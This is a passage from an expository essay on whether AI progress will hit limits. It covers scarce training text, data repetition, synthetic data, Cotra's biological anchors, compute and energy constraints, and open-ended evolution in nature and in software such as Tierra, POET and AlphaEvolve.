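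The shortage is worse in languages other than English. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If the same share applied to the usable stock, there would be about four trillion tokens of Chinese, less than a third of what Llama 3 was trained on. Chinese developers can also train on English, but English text won't teach a model much about Chinese law or local affairs.

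The shortage hasn't stopped pretraining from improving so far. OpenAI reported a fall in loss for 2026, but it keeps its training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new human text, repeated text or text generated by other models.

### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it to repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023):

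D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15.4, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| unlimited | 16.4 |

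Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes, but by 40 passes further repeats add almost nothing. The formula fitted to these results has a ceiling for a fixed set of text, but any formula of this form would have one, as does the hyperbola that biologists fitted to the bacteria. The data are therefore better evidence that returns fall sharply than of where the exact limit lies.

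Later experiments found that the four-pass rule depends on the text and the model. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving for up to 12 passes through text written by other models. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models did better on repeated passes through a small high-quality collection than on new but random web text. Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that repetition harms these models more than it harms ordinary ones.

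Repeating some training data much more than the rest is especially harmful. Danny Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times could make a model with 800 million parameters perform only as well as one half its size, although 90% of the tokens it read were still unique. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* criticises their use of the same amount of text for models of every size, but also finds that performance suffers when some documents appear repeatedly. Web collections contain many near-copies that filters miss, so developers may be losing some performance this way without intending to.

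### Better data or better models

Developers can also get more from the web by choosing text more carefully. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this has helped. They took one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on different training sets aren't comparable.

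At the largest size tested, 10^19 arithmetic operations, models trained on the 2025 data reached the same score as those trained on the 2019 data with a twelfth of the computing power. Better models reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 3.7. The two improvements were nearly independent, so together they imply about a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. That is less than the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that Genewein and colleagues assumed.

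Training Chinchilla took about 60,000 times as much computation as these runs. Patel and Han point out that careful data selection probably matters most for small models, which can store little. They also think better designs have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment at one small size can't measure. The choice of test may also have favoured the data, because the newest collections rely on programs trained to pick text that improves model performance. Their makers were therefore partly selecting for high scores on standard benchmarks.

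*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested five filters on a sample of 670 million tokens from the web. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. Small models learned best from filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters learned best from the whole sample once they had trained for long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, probably because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appeared in the same document.

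If this holds at full scale, there is more usable text than Villalobos and colleagues assumed, because they discarded most of the web. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token collection would beat training on a filtered version only above about 10^30 operations, 20 times the computation at which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of usable text.

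### Text that models write

A language model can produce unlimited text. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or three times Llama 3's training set in a year. But a model trained only on another model's output can't gain any information about the world that the first model lacked, and it may lose some that the first model had.

Suppose that one document in 100 mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. If the next model trains only on 100 documents generated by the first, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none mentions the disease, and then no later model trained this way can learn about it. Populations lose rare genes by chance in the same way. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that repeated training on model output makes text narrower and less realistic, an effect called model collapse.

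Keeping the original data largely prevents model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied a simple statistical model in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the total error never exceeded about 1.64 times that of the first generation. Developers can keep their old data, so they can manage the risk of collapse.

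Rewriting existing text seems to speed up training when the rewritten text is mixed with the original. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training only on web pages that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the originals. Training on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast at larger data budgets. Rephrasing adds no facts, but it may make the facts easier to learn. It therefore helps developers get more out of human text, though they still depend on it.

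### Tasks that check the answers

A model can learn something new from checkable tasks, because the checker supplies information that the model lacked. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 1% of its attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts and a computer tests each program, about ten will pass, and a developer can train the model on only those correct programs. As with natural selection, though, there is nothing to select if no attempt succeeds.

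Games were the first clear success for training without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself, far more than any person could play, but it used this data very inefficiently.

Language models have since improved greatly by training on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's o3 improved this way, although it predicts human text hardly any better than GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The returns still diminish. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give steady log-linear gains over thousands of steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the total number of steps by a fixed factor.

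It is less clear how far this method extends. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but nobody can quickly check a business plan or a theory of ageing. Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other problems, as careful reasoning plausibly does, but they can't supply missing facts about a particular disease or country.

### What children's efficiency means for machines

A child with a genome of 750 megabytes can master a language from about 50 million words and a few years of experience. Models that need trillions of tokens therefore use data inefficiently, at least for learning language, and a shortage of text need not stop them from improving.

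In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, an amount comparable to what a human learns from. They estimated that combining repeated passes over the data, stronger safeguards against memorisation and many separately trained models would match the baseline method with about a fifth of the data. This is progress, but it required more computation, and models still learn much less than a child does from a similar amount of data.

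The existence proof doesn't show that engineers will find the rest. They don't know which of the child's advantages matter most, and some may depend on having a body or on years of close attention from other people. Progress with human-scale data has also been uneven. The best BLiMP score that Bazin and colleagues report comes from the second BabyLM contest, in 2024, and the winners of the third didn't beat it. The contestants were mostly small academic teams, so this is only weak evidence that the problem is hard.

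Children's efficiency is also weak evidence about learning things that nobody yet knows. A child learns a language from people who already speak it and want to be understood. A model that learned as efficiently would get more out of existing text, but it would still need data from a trial to discover how an untested drug affects patients.

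## How much computation evolution, brains and machines use

Repeated passes over old text and practice on checkable tasks both make up for scarce data by using more computation, so the next possible limit is computing power. Two biological reference points are the computation one brain does while growing up and the computation all nervous systems have done since they first evolved. They differ by a factor of about 10^17, and it is debatable which of them training a machine resembles.

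### Cotra's biological anchors

The most explicit attempt to forecast AI from biology is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how many FLOP (arithmetic operations) it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford them.

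Her lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP. This is the brain's speed, about 10^15 FLOP a second, multiplied by 10^9 seconds (32 years), roughly how long a person takes to reach peak productivity.

The speed is the uncertain part. Brains don't do arithmetic, so the figure is the speed a computer would need to perform the same tasks. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith, estimates this speed using four methods, one of which counts signals. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a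 second is enough. Over 32 years, his range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Cotra didn't expect engineers to match a brain's efficiency. Models in 2020 already needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, babies start with useful predispositions, and manufactured things tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She therefore raised the median to 10^27. She then gave all the lower values less probability, because some company would already have built transformative AI if it took so little computation, and this raised the median to 10^28.

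The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago. Cotra rounds this to 10^16 seconds. She assumes that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that a typical one was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP a second. Then:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

Basing the estimate on worms makes some sense because, by these figures, today's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP a second, slightly more than the total for seven billion human brains. Humans have also been numerous only very recently. But estimates of the number of nematodes range from 10^20 to 10^22, which alone could move the total by a factor of ten in either direction. The total also counts only nervous systems, and repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating bodies and surroundings as well.

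The other four anchors use the brain's speed but not its lifetime. Cotra supposes that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, and calculates:

Training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (horizon length) × (number of horizons)

The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company. The number of horizons needed for training grows with the number of parameters, though a little more slowly. In three of the anchors, the model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in a brain. With a horizon of 32 seconds, it needs roughly 3 × 10^13 horizons of experience, which takes 10^31 FLOP. The genome anchor has a horizon of several years but only 750 million parameters,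 one for each byte of the human genome.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (days to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little. When she combined these weights with forecasts of prices, spending and better methods, the median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

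### Yudkowsky's objection

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted strong AI for 2010 by comparing computers with brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that Cotra's forecast makes the same mistake in a more elaborate way. Yudkowsky argues that biology and engineering use computation differently, so we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Similarly, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that was no reason to predict that AI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

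This is a good objection to the evolution anchor, because natural selection has no equivalent of backpropagation and nearly all of the 10^41 operations took place in small animals looking for food. The objection is weaker against the lifetime anchor, since a growing brain and a model in training at least both adjust their connections in response to experience.

Cotra's argument doesn't require the processes to be alike if the anchors are only rough bounds. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI, and researchers may find a cheaper way first, so Epoch AI calls the date when such training becomes affordable a "soft upper bound" on when AI will arrive. Cotra also gives reasons to think that engineers can do better than evolution. They can use smaller populations, since the number of worms in the sea depends on the food supply, not on how many a search needs. They can also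 test directly for the ability they want, whereas an animal's reproductive success depends heavily on luck.

Yudkowsky replies that an upper bound shouldn't be used as a best guess. If someone will probably find a method that needs less computation, the median date should be earlier than the one the brute-force calculation gives. He seems right, and Cotra did present 2050 as a median. But Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) recounts that when Yudkowsky tries an estimate himself, he puts the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, which is almost exactly the range Cotra's anchors cover. He and Cotra disagree mainly about whether anyone can say where in that range the answer lies.

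### The forecast against the models of 2026

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reports that many used far fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov comments in the thread that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

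Training these models therefore took about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the raw lifetime figure of 10^24. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP a second, that is no more than a person uses by age 32. By Cotra's estimate, evolution used that much every ten seconds. Models of this size write software and help to prove theorems, whereas a process that learned only as efficiently as evolution should have made no progress with so little computation.

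But Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020, and a FLOP has since become more useful. If methods improved threefold a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020, just above the lifetime anchor's median. If they improved sixfold a year, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30, just below the short-horizon anchor's median. These are the two lowest anchors in the table, and Cotra gave them a combined weight of one quarter.

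That counts in their favour only if today's models are close to transformative, which is disputed. No model has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A higher anchor could still be right about how much computation is needed for the abilities that models lack, such as learning a new job over several months without forgetting the old one.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that events have already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can do most tasks that take a person seconds and is approaching tasks that take a day, yet we still don't have human-level AI. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the horizon in Cotra's calculation, which is how long a model works before it gets feedback in training. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now work for hours, which suggests that skills learned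 over short horizons carry over to long ones, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

Comparing a training run to evolution is also problematic because evolution's total includes every lineage that died out, whereas 10^26 FLOP covers only the run that produced the finished model. That figure omits the failed experiments that taught engineers how to train the model, and the computation done by the brains of the people who wrote the training text. A machine that learns from human writing gets the results of human evolution and culture without repeating the computation, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have produced a mind from scratch with 10^26 FLOP.

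Alexander thinks the report's forecast dates are about twenty years too late, and he traces the error to one input. Drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, he reports that Cotra came close on spending and chip prices but expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had relied on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers had already found the easy improvements in image classification, but plenty of improvements remained to be found at the frontier.

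Small errors in a growth rate compound. The medium-horizon anchor is about 3 × 10^11 times the computation used to train GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Cotra's model, it takes 21 years to increase that much. At 10.7-fold, the rate Crox found, it takes 11. (Cotra's own date was later than the 21 years implies because she expected growth in spending to slow after 2025.) Alexander finds that dropping all the anchors except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

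### Algorithmic progress

Measuring how much methods have improved is hard because the tests keep changing. A model from 2025 scores nearly 100% on a benchmark from 2020, so that benchmark can't measure how much better the model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. It is 50% when the two are equal and rises towards 100% along an S-shaped curve as the model's ability increases. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests.

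A common scale for ability lets us compare how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues estimate that this amount falls roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP next year and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP the year after.

The true rate could easily be higher or lower. Outsiders have had to guess how much computation many models used, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that their guesses for Claude were generally too high. Estimates of the rate that relied on those guesses would be too low, because they attributed to hardware some gains that came from better methods. Patel and Han's small training runs suggest a lower rate, with gains of only 1.9-fold a year.

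The disagreement arises partly because the benefit of many improvements depends on scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that saves about 10% of the computation at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. No single number describes such an improvement. An engineer testing it on a small model would probably discard it, and a developer who could never afford a large run would never benefit from it.

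Gains in training efficiency make any ceiling stated in FLOP hard to interpret. Suppose power and money limited training runs to 10^28 FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run of that size in five years would achieve as much as a run nearly 8,000 times larger would today, so performance would keep rising despite the fixed limit on hardware. Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. Anthropic once supported 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, because the higher figure misses some very capable models.

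Better methods now seem to account for most of the improvement in AI. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60% to 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

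Training efficiency can't improve forever, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation, though nobody knows what it is for the tasks that matter. If a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, then training that uses 10^26 FLOP could in principle become about a hundred times more efficient, at least for the things people learn. At sixfold a year, that improvement would take less than three years, and after that the brain would no longer be evidence that more is possible. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime of learning takes at least as much computation as the training does, so the brain already isn't evidence that training can become more efficient.

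### Chips, money, power and delay

Better methods also depend partly on hardware, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

A developer may not be able to put all of that into one run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 chips for about three months. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You didn't expect a run of that size before 2027. If new models came out every two years, making each one a hundred times larger than the last would require capacity to grow tenfold every year, which he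 considers unrealistic. With three years between models, capacity would still have to grow almost fivefold every year.

The leading AI companies have so far been able to grow faster than the industry around them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could expand three to five times by taking a larger share. Epoch AI points out that once they can't increase their share any further, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. They also compete with their own customers for computing power, because demand for running models is growing faster than the capacity to run them.

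If a company rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 40% of their maximum speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. At the same price, 10^30 FLOP would cost $1.4 trillion, while AI companies' total capital spending is only now approaching $1 trillion. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP would cost about a billion times what the whole world produces in a year.

200,000 H100s draw 140 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. A run a hundred times larger, on the same chips and in the same three months, would need 14 gigawatts, the output of about 14 large nuclear reactors. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a run each constraint would allow by the end of the decade. Power was the tightest constraint, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, followed by chip production at 9 × 10^29. The margins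 of error are wide, but even the estimate for power is 2,000 times the computation used to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

They thought delay between chips would limit training only at around 3 × 10^31 operations, but unlike the other limits, this one can't be removed by spending more money. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must happen in sequence. If signals take two seconds to pass through every layer and between all the chips, a three-month run (7.8 million seconds) can have at most 3.9 million steps, however many chips it uses. Extra chips can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the additional text hardly improves the step. Developers would then have to train for longer, shorten the delays, or find methods that need fewer steps.

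Most of these are limits on how fast computing power can grow. People can build more power stations and chip factories, so a limit for 2030 may not apply in 2040. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, if investment stopped rising, better hardware and methods would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, provided researchers could keep finding improvements with the machines they already had.

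### The energy floor

Physics sets a lower limit on the energy that ordinary computing uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 uses 700 watts to do 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^−13 joules for each. The brain's figure depends on which of Carlsmith's speeds is right. Taking 25 watts for the whole brain:

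| | Joules per operation | Multiple of the minimum for erasing one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, if it does 10^17 FLOP a second | 2.5 × 10^−16 | 84,000 |
| Brain, if it does 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^−14 | 8.4 million |
| H100 chip | 7 × 10^−13 | 240 million |
| Brain, if it does 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^−12 | 840 million |

On the middle estimate of how much computation a brain does, it is 28 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 chip, but on the lowest estimate it is less efficient. The common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than computers therefore depends on a quantity that is still uncertain. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, narrows the gap a little because it needs roughly a third less energy per operation than the H100.

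The last column overstates how much efficiency can still improve, because a single multiplication in a conventional chip erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy, which would still allow nearly 18 more doublings in efficiency. Carlsmith uses the same physics to estimate an upper limit on how much computation a brain could be doing. On 25 watts at body temperature, a brain can't erase more than about 8 × 10^21 bits a second, and he thinks it unlikely that matching one takes more than 10^21 FLOP a second.

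Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in theory use less energy, though nobody has built a practical one that does, and it would have to run slowly. The limit does cap how many operations a conventional machine can perform per joule, but today's machines are far below that cap. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, repeating evolution's 10^41 operations at the limit would take about as much energy as the world now uses in 500 years. On H100s, it would take as much as the world now uses in more than 100 million years.

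## Whether new problems keep coming in nature and in machines

More computing power helps a learner only while it has something left to learn. Living things have kept changing for almost four billion years, and one explanation is that they keep creating problems for one another. If that is what keeps life from reaching a limit, a machine that works on a fixed set of tasks may lack an important source of new problems. But many organisms have hardly changed over very long periods, and programs that evolve inside computers usually stop producing anything new quite early.

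### How organisms create problems for one another

Rough-skinned newts in western North America contain tetrodotoxin, the nerve poison that cured amblyopia in mice and cats. Common garter snakes can eat the newts because the snakes have evolved resistance to the poison. Through a process called coevolution, greater resistance in the snakes favours more poisonous newts, which in turn favour still more resistant snakes.

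Leigh Van Valen found that in many groups of fossils, long-established lineages were no less likely to die out than new ones. He inferred that species keep adapting without getting any safer, because their rivals, predators and parasites adapt too. In 1973 he named this idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

These arms races can end. Charles Hanifin and colleagues reported in 2008 that in up to a third of the places they compared, the snakes were so resistant that no local newt could stop them, so further resistance would gain those snakes nothing. Rivals can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) describes this in pairs of networks where one makes fake pictures and the other learns to spot them. The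 fakes can look finished while the networks' parameters are still cycling.

Organisms also create new ways to live. Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air, which poisoned many older microbes but later let animals get far more energy from food. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, compare such innovations to cooking. A cook can make only a few things from flour and milk at first, but each product, such as dough, bread or crumbs, can become an ingredient in others.

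The largest changes of this kind are the major transitions, in which things that used to reproduce alone become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The complex cells of animals and plants probably began when a bacterium started living inside another microbe, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. A transition can also change what evolution can produce next. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which allowed organisms to evolve networks of genes.

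Crude multicellularity seems easy to evolve. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported that yeast evolved to grow in clusters within 60 days when they kept only the cells that sank fastest. In a later experiment, the clusters reached about 20,000 times their original size after about 3,000 generations. But the researchers chose what to select for. Complex cells, by contrast, apparently originated only once. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of major transitions, thought that the transitions they described could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. A list of past transitions is therefore weak evidence that evolution will go on producing them.

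### Evidence that evolution often goes nowhere

Gene Hunt analysed more than 250 fossil records of traits tracked over time within a lineage and found a steady direction of change in only about 5% of them. The rest were split about evenly between random wandering and stasis, in which a trait stays close to the same value. Stasis shows that a lineage's body doesn't have to keep changing when its environment does, but the lineage may still be adapting in ways the fossils don't record, since they preserve shells and bones but not immune systems.

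Most organisms are still single cells, and some lineages have become simpler. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish, descend from relatives of jellyfish and have lost their nerves and gut. Yet the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould argued that this increase needs no special explanation, because life began about as simple as it could be and had room to vary only toward greater complexity.

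In a simple model of this process, 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of zero. At every step, each moves up or down one unit at random but cannot go below zero. After 100 steps, the average complexity is about 8 and the highest is about 34. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 80 and the highest about 340. The highest value keeps rising although nothing favours complexity, and the most common values are still near zero.

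Gould's random walk has no ceiling, so it doesn't imply that complexity must stop increasing. But reaching ten times the highest complexity so far takes a hundred times as long. Since this record rises in a random walk without any upward push, a rising record doesn't by itself show that some process pushes intelligence upwards.

Biologists can check for such a push by looking at lineages well above the minimum. If change is random, these lineages should get simpler about as often as they get more complex. In 1994, Daniel McShea found roughly this in mammal backbones. But in 2008, Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues found that many separate crustacean lineages had evolved a greater variety of limbs. Gould's account therefore fits some traits and not others, and neither backbones nor limbs can serve as a proxy for intelligence.

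### Two definitions of open-endedness

An open-ended process keeps producing new and learnable forms or problems instead of settling. In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure this, called activity statistics. The activity of a system's component, such as a genotype or a family of fossil animals, is the number of periods it has survived. Researchers track the number of components, their average activity, and how many new ones last long enough to count as successes.

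Some components last through luck, so the researchers also run a "shadow" version of the system in which survival is random. Only components that last longer than would be expected from the shadow version count as adaptive successes. Evolution is unbounded on this test if new successes keep appearing while either diversity or average activity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues found that the fossil record passed the test but the artificial systems they tried did not. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his program Geb had passed.

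Geb's simulated creatures were very simple compared with animals. The statistics measure how many components succeed and for how long, but not what those components can do. No finite record can show that growth will continue, a problem biologists also had with the bacterial fitness curves.

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different definition in 2024: a system is open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict them. The outputs are novel if later ones are harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far. They are learnable if seeing more of the system's history makes a given later output easier to predict.

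Suppose a program tosses a fair coin once on the first day, twice on the second, and so on. An observer who has watched for ten days expects a loss of 20 bits when predicting day 20 and 30 bits when predicting day 30. The loss keeps rising, so the output is novel. But watching for another nine days doesn't reduce the loss for day 20, because earlier tosses contain no information about later ones. The output isn't learnable, so the program isn't open-ended.

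This definition excludes noise, but whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone with a poor memory might stop learning from a system that someone else could still learn a great deal from. The definition also includes narrow systems. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, who were surprised by its moves and improved by studying them, though it could only play Go.

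### Evolution inside a computer

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He put it into Tierra, a block of computer memory where copying sometimes introduced errors. The copies competed for memory and processor time. Soon a parasite of 45 instructions evolved, which had lost its copying code and used its neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites (The Brighter Side of News, *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*).

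After this burst, Tierra produced mostly variations on existing programs. Short programs copy themselves faster, so selection tended to shorten them, and they competed only for memory and processor time. Guttenberg and colleagues describe similar stalls in many artificial worlds, where often one type crowds out the rest or being simple becomes as advantageous as being complex. They write that researchers have overcome both problems in some systems, but that these systems usually go on to produce more of the same, with no new kind of individual. They are more hopeful about neural networks, whose progress in 2018 seemed to be limited by data and computing time, not by saturation of the training method.

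The Avida software gives each self-copying program its own protected memory and rewards useful calculations with extra processor time. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, who founded the bacterial experiment, and his colleagues rewarded nine logic operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest took at least 19 instructions, and 23 of 50 populations evolved it. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, none of 50 populations evolved it. The easier operations served as steps towards it. But a program that could do all nine could gain no more processor time from calculation, because the researchers rewarded no other operations.

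POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves problems as well as solutions. Simulated two-legged walkers have to cross obstacle courses. The program makes altered copies of the courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on others. Some of the resulting walkers crossed courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not.

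The original courses could vary in only a few features, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. In 2020 the team added a richer way of generating terrain and counted how many new courses the walkers solved. The count levelled off with the original method but was still rising with the new one when the runs ended. This supports the idea that a shortage of new problems had caused the plateau. However, every course still required walking forwards over rough ground. Miikkulainen (2026), in *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, lists changing environments as one of eight elements that could make artificial evolution more open-ended. POET lacks another of the eight, major transitions.

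### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

These systems relied on random changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has a language model propose the changes instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which the system keeps a population of programs, the language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

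AlphaEvolve's gains vary widely. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres all touching a central one, one more than the previous record. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%, and reduced one type of DNA-sequencing error by 30%. Much of the difference presumably reflects how good the earlier solutions were. Mathematicians had worked on the sphere problem for a long time, while the power-grid network had been failing on 86% of its problems.

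People still have to state the problem, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. A typical run made a few large jumps and spent most of its effort on branches that led nowhere. About 30% of the lines added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted. In 13 of 15 cases on mathematical tasks, using 24 trials to adjust the numbers in a program from partway through a run matched or beat the run's final result. So some of what looks like the invention of new algorithms is the adjustment of numbers in existing ones.

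That study didn't include AlphaEvolve, and each run had only 100 rounds. On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically appeared about three-quarters of the way through, so longer runs might well have found better ones. Gains on visible tests also didn't always carry over to hidden ones. On one programming contest, two systems improved on the visible tests, but on the hidden tests one gained about 1,600 rating points and the other lost about as many.

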